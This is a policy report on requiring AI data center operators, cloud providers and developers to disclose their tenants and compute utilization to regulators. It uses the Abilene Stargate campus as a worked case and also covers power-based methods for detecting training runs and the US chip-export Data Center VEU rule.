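# Disclosing the tenants and utilization of AI data centers to regulators

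## Who owns, runs and rents an AI data center, and what each can see

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling, network connections and security. In an AI data center, most of those computers carry accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the arithmetic used in training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

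The company that trains a model in an AI data center often owns neither the building nor the chips. A government that wants to know who is training the most capable AI systems could therefore require each company that runs a data center to file a tenant report, which would list its major tenants, the capacity allocated to each, and how much of that capacity they use. But many of these companies rent out space and power and see little of what their tenants do with them.

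The regulator needs to know who controls each large block of accelerators, how big the block is, and how heavily they use it. It also needs to know which company between the landowner and the AI developer already has this information on record.

### From the land to the end user

The landowner sells or leases the site and doesn't need to know anything about computers. The building's owner pays for the shell and the heavy electrical and cooling equipment. The operator, which may be the owner or its contractor, runs the building and supplies power, cooling and security. The tenant rents space, power or the whole building under a lease or service contract, and usually installs the computers. The tenant may be a cloud provider, which is a company that owns or controls computers and rents access to them to its own customers. The end user is the person or organization whose workloads run on the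 computers.

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) sorts the industry by who provides the supporting infrastructure, who provides the hardware, and who uses the computing. One company may do all three, which the paper calls an enterprise data center. A big cloud company may own both the building and the machines and rent out the computing. In classic colocation, the landlord provides only the infrastructure, and customers bring hardware for their own use. Some customers that bring hardware are themselves cloud providers, so the landlord's tenant list names the provider but not the end users who rent from it.

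Financing has since added parties that this scheme leaves out. In August 2026 the asset manager Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to the AI developer Anthropic. Macquarie's funds and the Singaporean investor GIC own the platform. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic also took a $35 billion loan, backed by Google, to lease chips at five data centers. When a tenant leases its chips, the building, the chips and the workloads at one site can belong to three different companies. According to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026), Google has also promised to cover up to $44 billion of rent on data centers that it neither owns nor occupies if the tenants default. Such a guarantor would not appear on a list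 of owners, operators and tenants, though it has good reason to know who the tenants are.

One company can also fill several roles. A joint venture owns Hyperion, a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with about $27 billion in development costs. Funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Meta (2025) announced that it would manage the construction and the property. Meta also signed leases to use the campus, according to *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025) by Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl. Meta is therefore part-owner, property manager and tenant, and presumably the end user. If a regulator required Hyperion's operator to describe its tenants, Meta's own staff might well write the report on Meta.

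In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what computing providers could do for AI regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that when a developer runs its own data centers, no independent provider can check what the developer reports. They suggest that whistleblower schemes or direct inspections may be needed instead.

A company that occupies its own building has no tenant to name. A regulator would learn little about frontier training (training at or near the largest scale of computation in use) from a report that listed only "Google" as the occupant. Much of Google's computing is not available to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or uses it for other internal work, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

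Outsiders can already identify some owners and users of AI data centers without mandatory reporting. Epoch AI lists an owner of the chips for 90% of the sites in its database, but warns that this is "not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility". It names the AI labs that use the chips at 74% of the sites. It labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative", so both percentages include some guesses.

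### Four kinds of hosting

A tenant can rent racks in a shared room (retail colocation) or a whole floor, hall or building (wholesale leasing). In both cases, according to Pilz and Heim, the landlord supplies power, cooling, connectivity, security, backup and some hardware maintenance, while tenants install their own machines. They estimated that colocation buildings held 30 to 50% of the world's hardware, but called the estimate uncertain. Their impression in 2023 was that most large AI clusters were in buildings that belonged to the computers' owners.

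AI developers now sign large data center leases themselves. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* puts Anthropic's data center leasing deals at $530 billion, and Dina mentions $279 billion of leases that Meta has moved off its balance sheet. A tenant report is most useful when the AI developer signs the lease itself, because the landlord then knows the name the regulator wants. But as of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still got most of their computing from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. If one of those companies rents the building, the landlord's records identify the cloud company but may not identify the AI developer.

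Cloud providers rent out the computers themselves, in two main ways. With a bare-metal server, the customer gets the whole machine and is responsible for all the software on it. In a managed cloud, the provider keeps its own software, called a hypervisor, on the machine. The hypervisor can divide a server into several virtual machines and keep customers apart, and it lets the provider observe the hardware. Large AI jobs usually have their servers to themselves under both arrangements, so the difference for a regulator is mainly whether the provider has software running beneath the customer's. Heim and colleagues note that the provider controls the network even with bare metal.

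### What the operator knows from ordinary business

Heim and colleagues inventoried the data that cloud providers already hold, using privacy policies, other public material and interviews with commercial providers. Six of the interviews, held between October 2023 and February 2024, covered the technical measurements. This is limited evidence, and the study did not cover colocation landlords. The two colocation columns below are inferred from what a landlord supplies and meters, so they are less certain than the two cloud columns. The cloud columns are about the cloud provider, which may run the building itself or rent it from a landlord.

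"Billing" marks what a company must know in order to send an invoice. "Equipment" marks what it can measure on gear that it controls.

| | Retail colocation | Wholesale leasing | Bare metal | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract party | Billing | Billing | Billing | Billing |
| Reserved megawatts | Billing, as an allowance per rack | Billing | Provider can calculate it from the servers assigned (billing) | Provider can calculate it from the servers assigned (billing) |
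| Metered power | Equipment, by rack or circuit | Equipment, by hall or building | Equipment, by server | Equipment, by server |
| Number and type of accelerators | Tenant only, unless the landlord sold or services them | Tenant only, unless the landlord sold or services them | Billing | Billing |
| Network traffic | Equipment, for connections the landlord supplies; otherwise tenant only | Mostly tenant only | Equipment | Equipment |
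| Job length | Tenant only | Tenant only | Billing gives hours rented; start and end of a job, customer only | Billing gives hours rented; equipment gives job times if the provider schedules the jobs |
| End user | Tenant only | Tenant only | Billing gives the account holder; anyone behind it, customer only | Billing gives the account holder; anyone behind it, customer only |
| Model being trained | Tenant only | Tenant only | Customer only | Customer only |

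A landlord knows the tenant's name, the megawatts in the lease and the meter reading. It does not need to know whether the tenant is running 10,000 accelerators, 50,000 or none at all. However, Pilz and Heim found that most colocation companies also offer to sell customers hardware that is already in place, and a landlord that sold or repairs the servers will know what they contain.

The entries also differ in how much a regulator could trust them. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer can hardly falsify what hardware it has ordered or how long it holds it, because the provider's own systems assign the machines. Customers can more easily disguise who they are, since they can spoof much of their identifying information and the company on the contract may have a hidden owner. A tenant report might therefore give accurate megawatts and accelerator counts but name only a shell company.

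When a provider rents out bare metal servers, it has none of its own software on them, so it has trouble reading how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. It can still measure the power each server draws and the traffic between servers. A customer could change its software to disguise its power and traffic patterns, but this would probably make the software less efficient, and on a training run worth tens of millions of dollars the added expense may be prohibitive.

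No provider in the inventory looks at the model itself. Code, training data and settings are hidden from providers by design, and a provider would need direct access or new tools to check them. Heim and colleagues place some hope in confidential computing, which uses hardware features to let a customer prove one stated fact about a job without revealing anything else. When they wrote, however, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

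Even with complete records, people could disagree about who the end user is. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their models through services that run on Amazon, Google and Microsoft hardware. The developer and the cloud company share the revenue, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether the computing behind those services counts as the developer's. A regulator would have to define whose computing it is, because the answer can't be determined from meter readings or invoices.

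Landlords and tenants already have reasons to share some of the missing figures. Uptime Institute's *Colo and cloud contracts need sustainability data exchange* (2024) describes how operators compile energy, water and emissions data for a whole facility and allocate it among their tenants. The institute says tenants will in return need to tell the operator how they run their computers. It proposed standard tables for this exchange, which suggests that operators did not routinely have the information.

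Landlords also measure their own performance, since they owe tenants agreed levels of service. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (2026) proposes software for colocation companies that converts each tenant's service agreement into a database of rules and monitors compliance with them. A landlord with such a system would have both the tenants' contract terms and its own measurements, which are much of what a tenant report requires, but it would still lack information about the chips.

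### Four measures of utilization

"Utilization" has at least four meanings in this industry, and they can give very different figures for the same building in the same month.

*Leased share* is the capacity under contract divided by the capacity offered for rent. *Power utilization* is the average power a tenant draws divided by the power it has reserved. *Accelerator time in use* is the share of hours in which the installed chips are running a job. *Useful arithmetic* is the number of operations the training or other work required, divided by the number the chips could have performed running nonstop at top speed.

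Suppose a wholesale building has 100 megawatts to rent for computers. One tenant has reserved 80 megawatts, and the rest is vacant. The tenant has installed 50,000 accelerators, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Over a 30-day month, its equipment drew 56 megawatts on average. The accelerators could have worked for a total of 36 million hours (50,000 accelerators × 720 hours) and ran jobs for 32.4 million of them. Those jobs took 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The accelerators could have performed at most about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations that month (50,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second × 2,592,000 seconds).

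| Measure | Calculation | Result | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased share | 80 MW ÷ 100 MW | 80% | Landlord |
| Power utilization | 56 MW ÷ 80 MW | 70% | Landlord |
| Accelerator time in use | 32.4 million ÷ 36 million hours | 90% | Tenant |
| Useful arithmetic | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 34% | Tenant, or its customer |

The proportions in this invented example are ordinary. Epoch AI puts average power consumption at large AI sites at 60 to 80% of capacity. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites an experiment in which a computer with eight GPUs trained a large model for eight hours. The GPUs were busy 93% of the time on average, at a median power of 7.92 kilowatts. At that rate, 50,000 accelerators would draw about 49.5 megawatts, which leaves 6.5 megawatts in the example for storage and networking.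 Heim and colleagues assumed the 34% figure when they estimated how many chips a very large training run would need.

The gap between 90% and 34% arises because a chip can be busy without doing much arithmetic, for example while it moves data in and out of memory or waits for results from other chips. Power utilization differs from chip time for other reasons, including how many of the planned accelerators are installed. If the tenant had installed only half its accelerators and ran them in the same way, power utilization would drop to 35%, and a regulator might conclude that the site was half idle. Accelerator time would remain at 90% and useful arithmetic at 34%. A landlord therefore can't tell from power use alone whether a tenant is running a few machines hard or many machines lightly. Power also doesn't rise in proportion to computation, as Heim and colleagues caution, so a meter reading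 gives at best a rough estimate of the work done.

A tenant's measured utilization also depends on which meter is used. The tenant's computers draw 56 megawatts, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to that, according to Epoch AI. With an overhead of 25%, the utility's meter at the gate would register 70 megawatts. Measured against the 80 megawatts in the lease, the tenant would then appear to use 88% of its power instead of 70%.

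A cloud provider bills for the hours a customer holds a machine, whether or not the machine does anything, so billed hours can overstate use. The provider can use those hours and the type of chip to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, which is the chips' top speed multiplied by the time rented and by an assumed rate of useful work. They regard this chiefly as an upper limit on what a customer could have done. Better estimates need measurements from the machines, such as readings from the counters inside each chip that record the instructions it carries out, and providers rarely collect those for individual customers. A wholesale landlord cannot make even the simple calculation, because it doesn't know how many chips its tenant has or how fast they are. It would need a further series of assumptions to infer a training run from its figures in megawatts.

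### Keeping records, answering requests and reporting

A company can hold information for a regulator's benefit without sending it. Heim and colleagues use "record keeping" to mean collecting and storing data on customers and their use of the machines, and they separate this from any obligation to pass the data on. They argue that in many cases a provider should keep the information to itself and release it only under existing legal authority, such as a warrant. For a large training run, a regulator might instead require the provider to report without being asked.

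A regulator can learn more if operators must file routine reports than if they must only keep records. If an operator only has to store each tenant's power readings for two years, for example, the readings help after an accident or a suspected violation, when investigators know which building and which tenant to ask about. They won't reveal a cluster that nobody has noticed. Routine reports could, provided that every operator above some size files the same figures on the same schedule. But they also give the government a growing file of commercially sensitive facts, including tenants' names, which confidentiality clauses in the leases may protect.

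As a middle course, Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could obtain high-level utilization figures on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. They also see a use for aggregate, anonymous statistics, which could show national trends in computing. A regulator could not use these statistics to find out who is training which models.

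Reporting data also takes more work than storing it. A landlord can store meter readings as they arrive, but to report a tenant's utilization it must choose a numerator and a denominator, and two landlords that choose differently will submit figures that can't be compared. A colocation landlord has no stored record of accelerators, end users or hours of chip time. If it had to report these, it would have to require tenants in their leases to supply the figures, then pass on whatever they said.

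## The Abilene campus: what tenant and utilization figures would show about frontier training

Crusoe, a developer of AI data centers, built the campus in Abilene, Texas. The cloud company Oracle rents it and fills it with accelerators, which OpenAI, the end user, uses to train AI models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, estimates that all eight buildings are running, with 824 megawatts for computers. Abilene is the most advanced site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Enough is public about the campus to sketch what each company could put in a tenant report and to check what a regulator could infer from it.

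### Contracts, power and chips

Crusoe shares ownership of the campus with Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-center investment platform. Crusoe (2024) announced their $3.4 billion joint venture for the first phase of two buildings. Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase of six more buildings, which took the venture to $15 billion and the campus to 1.2 gigawatts. The 2025 announcement gives details of the design, including up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators in each building on a single network, but does not name Oracle or OpenAI.

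The law firm Kirkland & Ellis also did not name the tenant. Its *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025) says that a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant" (one of the largest cloud companies) had leased the whole first phase for the long term. Its *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025) uses nearly the same words for the full campus. In the trade press, Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl* mentions earlier reports that the tenant was Oracle.

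The eight buildings at Abilene can draw 1.2 gigawatts in total, of which 824 megawatts is for the computers and the rest is for cooling, lighting and other uses. Per building, that is about 147 megawatts in total and 103 for the computers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that companies have not been consistent about which of the two figures they announce, so a reporting form would have to specify one.

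Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and estimates that they are Nvidia B200s and B300s. (A GB200 combines B200 accelerators with an ordinary processor.) However, Oracle has told investors that some large AI customers prepay for their GPUs, or buy the GPUs themselves and supply them to Oracle, and that such hardware accounts for $75 billion of its large AI contracts. If OpenAI made either arrangement at Abilene, it might own some of the machines it rents.

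The Abilene campus would hold 400,000 accelerators if each of its eight buildings held 50,000, and Oracle's statements allow a rough check of that total. In June 2026, Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call* put deliveries at Abilene at 42% of total capacity. By September 10, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75%, according to co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk's remarks in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The increase of 33 percentage points would be 132,000 of the 400,000 accelerators, close to the 131,000 that Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered there during the quarter.

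### Three reports on one campus

The three companies could file something like the following. The capacity entries come from the sources above, and the rest are based on what each kind of company ordinarily meters or bills.

| | Crusoe, as operator | Oracle, as tenant and cloud provider | OpenAI, as end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the report | Oracle | OpenAI | Its own |
| Allocated capacity | Eight buildings, 824 MW for computers | About 400,000 accelerators | Accelerators assigned to each project |
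| Utilization | Leased share (100%) and power drawn by each building | Hours rented, power drawn by each server, perhaps accelerator time in use | Accelerator time in use and useful arithmetic |
| Evidence of frontier training | None directly | Size of the cluster, network traffic, length of large jobs if Oracle schedules them | Model, dates and total operations |

OpenAI's name first appears in Oracle's report. Crusoe's managers, like anyone who follows the industry, know that OpenAI uses the campus, but their lease is with Oracle. If a rule required operators to report only their tenants, "Oracle, 824 megawatts" would be a truthful and complete answer from Crusoe. A regulator could ask Crusoe to add any end user it knows of, but Crusoe would then be reporting on a contract it isn't party to, and it couldn't vouch for how much of the campus OpenAI has or for how long.

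Whether a landlord's report would identify the AI company using a campus depends on the deal. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*), so SB Energy's report would name OpenAI as the tenant.

A tenant list can also go out of date or cover more than one project. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. A report from Crusoe on "Abilene" would now need separate lines for Oracle and Microsoft, because a single total would mix the computing of two rival AI developers.

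Oracle has published one utilization figure. Magouyrk told investors that "GPU utilization" across Oracle's whole fleet was 97.9% in the quarter. He didn't define the term, but he went on to talk about customers renewing their contracts, so it probably means the share of GPUs that customers were paying for. A regulator who took it to mean the share of the GPUs' peak arithmetic capacity that did useful work, which is more typically 40%, would overestimate the computation by a factor of 2.4.

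### From megawatts to total training computation

A regulator who knew only that a tenant had two of the Abilene buildings, with 206 megawatts for computers, would need four steps to infer a training run from that.

1. **Megawatts to accelerators.** Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the power available for computers by the power of one chip, multiplied by an overhead for the rest of the server and the rest of the computer room. For Nvidia's GB200 racks the combined overhead is a factor of 1.74. At Abilene, 103 megawatts for 50,000 accelerators is 2.06 kilowatts each, of which the chip itself takes nearly 1.2. So 206 megawatts supply 100,000 accelerators.
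2. **Accelerators to peak speed.** Assume that each can perform 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Together they peak at 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.
3. **Peak speed to useful speed.** Assume 40% useful arithmetic. That leaves 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.
4. **Useful speed to a total.** Multiply by time. The cluster passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations after a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. In 90 days (7.78 million seconds) it reaches about 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

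Of these inputs, the landlord can document only the 206 megawatts.

Executive Order 14110, in force in the United States from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A proposed US rule for computing clusters also has a threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, measured at peak speed, which this example would exceed by a factor of 2.5. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators for 90 days, with useful arithmetic at 34% of peak speed, to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But an H100's peak speed is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so that cluster would reach about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and 38,000 accelerators would be enough.

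On the same assumptions, a single Abilene building would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 23 days, and the whole campus in less than three. Anyone with 100 megawatts of recent accelerators can train at this scale within a month, so a landlord's report could show which tenants are able to do it, but not whether they have.

#### How far the answer moves

The example's speed of 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> is about half what Epoch AI's figures imply for these chips. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because, to its knowledge, most frontier training uses 8-bit numbers. Chips typically handle 16-bit numbers at half that speed, so 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> would be right for a developer that trains in the older 16-bit format. A regulator who doesn't know which format a developer uses is already uncertain by a factor of two.

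The table keeps the power at 206 megawatts and changes one assumption at a time. The H100 row assumes that each accelerator uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking. The row for newer chips uses the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects for another Stargate campus, about 2.1 times the ratio at Abilene.

| Change from the example | Useful operations per second | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> | Total in 90 days |
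|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 11.6 | 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 20% useful arithmetic | 5.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 23 | 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 8-bit numbers | 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 5.8 | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| H100s | 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 20 | 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Newer chips, as projected for Shackelford | 2.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 5.5 | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The errors also multiply. Over 90 days, H100s at 20% would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The newer chips, using 8-bit numbers at 40%, would perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, 14 times as many from the same building and lease. Knowing the chip type would narrow this range considerably, and Oracle has that information on its invoices.

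According to Magouyrk, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene. Oracle didn't say how much computation this took, but Epoch AI's dates give an approximate ceiling. The campus had the equivalent of 127,000 H100s from late September 2025, 255,000 from late December and 509,000 from late May 2026. If all of them had run 8-bit training at 40% of their peak speed until September 10, when Magouyrk spoke, they would have performed about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Whatever part of GPT-6 Astra's training took place at Abilene probably used less, since it must have ended before the release and OpenAI presumably had other uses for the machines. Utilization figures from Oracle would lower the ceiling, but only OpenAI could say how much of the remaining computation went into the model.

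### Whether utilization separates training from serving users

An AI developer uses the same accelerators for training models and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Crusoe said it designed the Abilene buildings for both. Either can keep the chips busy around the clock, so a high utilization figure does not distinguish training from inference.

Heim and colleagues distinguish compute accounting, which estimates a customer's total computation, from workload classification, which tries to identify the kind of work. Accounting alone can't distinguish one enormous training run from a hundred small ones or three months of answering users' questions if the total is the same. It can still rule out a large run if the customer's entire use is below the threshold.

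For classification, they distinguish four stages in a model's life: design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. Their simplest test is whether a customer has asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network, and for how long. This test was useful for a cloud company with thousands of small customers, but Abilene has only one customer, and the test would always flag it.

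Their more precise tests measure how the machines behave. They expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of accelerators working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data with each other in regular patterns and little with the internet. Serving users, by contrast, requires a steady flow of requests and answers. They propose that a provider first list the few hardware configurations on which frontier training is practical, then collect examples of known jobs on each and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers would declare their workloads, and the provider would check the declarations against the results and follow up on doubtful cases.

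The research available to Heim and colleagues was encouraging, but the test conditions were artificial. One classifier, trained on data from a computing cluster at MIT, was 95% accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator.

#### Experiments from 2026

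Researchers have since tested the idea at three distances from the chip, the closest being inside the chip itself. Nvidia's accelerators continuously report physical readings such as power, temperature, memory use and traffic with the rest of the computer. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and misclassified 3.06% of the rest as training.

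This work used about 117 GPU-hours in total, on machines with at most eight GPUs, far fewer than the 50,000 in a single building. A classifier trained on one data-center GPU model generally remained more than 90% accurate on another, so the method seems to transfer to some extent. But it requires software on the tenant's machines, so Crusoe could not use it, and Oracle may not be able to either if OpenAI rents bare-metal servers.

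In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and it told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step that updates the model, which inference lacks. An inspector's probe doesn't depend on software that the operator controls, but somebody would have to install it on individual machines and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, so it is still unknown whether the result holds for other hardware.

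A landlord's equipment is further away, at the power feed to a hall or building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for that position, based on the rhythm of large training runs. Power rises while all the accelerators calculate at the same time and falls while they exchange results. The cycle takes about a second, and because the machines are synchronized, it is large enough to be visible in the power draw of the whole facility. Inference has no such shared cycle, since requests arrive and finish at different times. In a real training run, the frequency drifts as slow or overheated machines hold up the others, so the method uses an algorithm from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a changing frequency.

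In simulations of a data center, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site with no training runs would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the periods statistically, which could reduce the chance of a false alarm to about one in a thousand per day of observation.

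The data were synthetic, because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. Published measurements support the training half of the model, but the researchers built the inference half themselves and haven't checked it against real power traces. Workloads other than training can also produce a similar rhythm in power use, including servers that only process incoming prompts and the bulk evaluation of a finished model. Batteries that smooth the load for the grid can flatten the signal before it reaches the meter.

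All three papers also tested disguised training. Detection usually still worked, or recovered once the researchers adapted their methods, and effective disguises tended to require a lot of extra computing. But Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% in the hardest cases. For a routine tenant report, the more basic obstacle is how often the meter takes readings. Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second the detection rate fell to 33%, and at one every two seconds the method did no better than chance. Billing meters commonly record a value every 15 minutes, which is 1,800 times too slow.

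Abilene takes power both from the grid and from gas turbines on the site, so the utility's meter measures only part of the load. Crusoe would have to report readings from meters on the buildings.

#### Annual averages, mixed use and reinforcement learning

Averaging over a year removes the rhythm and most of the slower changes. Suppose two tenants have each reserved 206 megawatts. One trains a model for 90 days at 80% of its reserved power, then serves users for the other 275 days at 65%. The other tenant serves users all year at 69%. Both would report an annual power utilization of 69%, although the first could have used 7.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training.

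Monthly figures would show a jump in the first tenant's power consumption, but at a new site a jump can just as easily come from newly installed machines. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity at Abilene doubled in December 2025, doubled again in May 2026 and had grown by another half by September. A regulator would therefore need each month's installed capacity to interpret the power drawn.

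A developer can also train and serve users on one campus at the same time. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues gave 90% of the peak power to one dominant job, with small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. If OpenAI used three buildings for training and five for serving users, the campus total would combine the two, and a figure for each building would be much more informative. Even then, the developer may be allowed to fine-tune models or do small training runs. The detector would find those too, but it can't measure their size.

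Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the system adjusts the model toward what scored well. Generating the attempts is the same computation as serving users, so a large share of a training run can look like inference on any meter. The machines that generate the attempts also don't have to synchronize with the ones that update the model, and Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to training in which they do. Heim and colleagues classed reinforcement learning as enhancement and assumed it used a smaller data set than the main training. Where developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, a classifier built around the steady training runs of 2024 could miss much of the computation that goes into a model.

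#### Training at several sites

OpenAI's second large Stargate campus, Shackelford, is under construction 20 kilometers from Abilene. Oracle will own the chips there too, but a different company, Vantage, is developing the campus. A training run that used both campuses would appear in two landlords' reports, and each landlord would see an Oracle building drawing power. Two clusters that each deliver 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second would together pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 11.6 days, with each doing half of the work.

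Developers have a reason to do this besides avoiding a threshold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run in two years could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s if trends continued, compared with the 1.02 million at Abilene.

Cloud providers can combine information from different sites more easily than landlords can. According to announcements from 2025, Oracle was to own the hardware at five of Stargate's seven US sites, and those five have four different developers. One report from Oracle could cover what would otherwise take four developers' reports, if it listed the sites by end user. Heim and colleagues add that providers should record the rate of computation as well as the total. If a customer trains part of a model with one provider and finishes it with another, each provider's total may fall below the threshold, but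 the rate would show that each cluster was large enough to matter. Traffic in and out of a cluster could also indicate whether machines elsewhere were being used for the same training run.

### What satellite images and permits already show

Much of what Crusoe could report about Abilene is already public. Large data centers have chillers outside the buildings or on the roofs, where Epoch AI can count them in satellite images. It estimates each chiller's capacity from its type and size, using details such as the 24 fans on each chiller at Abilene. It then multiplies the number of chillers by the capacity of each, and divides by an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers, to estimate the power available for computing. Local permits add building plans, completion dates and the size of generators.

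At Abilene, six sources and methods gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Epoch expects about 80% of the computing power estimates in its database to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A landlord's report would replace the power estimate with a meter reading. This would only modestly improve the calculation of training computation, because a wrong assumption about either the number format or the chip type can change the result by a factor of two.

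Outsiders have more trouble telling when buildings start running. In its report of April 17, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were running. Five days later Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which is only two buildings, and Epoch AI now dates the other two to late May. Even that may have been early, since Oracle's 42% in June corresponds to about three and a half buildings. Epoch AI's evidence includes the number of cars parked outside. For the last two buildings, it has no date from Oracle and extrapolates from how long an earlier building took. Crusoe and Oracle could settle these questions with a short statement of when each building started running.

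The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own. Regulators could check tenant reports the same way. If an operator reported 50 megawatts from a building with cooling for 150, it would need to explain the gap, though the reason might simply be that half the racks had not arrived.

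Reports would add more at sites that nobody has studied. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The database may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says that even when it has analyzed a site perfectly, it sometimes can't tell who uses the site or what share they have, because AI developers and cloud companies often keep those arrangements secret. An operator could at least report the cloud company's name and its share of the building.

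## Customer and utilization reports under US chip-export authorizations

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, created the Data Center Validated End User program, which covered only data centers abroad. Once BIS had approved a data center, exporters could send it controlled AI chips without a license for each shipment. In return, the data center had to report to BIS twice a year who its customers were and how they used the computing. BIS dropped the requirement to report utilization three months later, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the amended rule. A year after that, the public list of approved companies still included no data centers.

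### What the October 2024 rule required

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. In October 2023, BIS extended the license requirement to many countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS already had a validated end user program, which let approved companies in China and India receive goods such as chipmaking equipment. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) later opened the program to data centers in any country where the chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

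Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments would decide on each application. They would also consider whether the host country's government had assured the United States that the chips would be used safely and securely. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, promised that the program would "rigorously vet applicants", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

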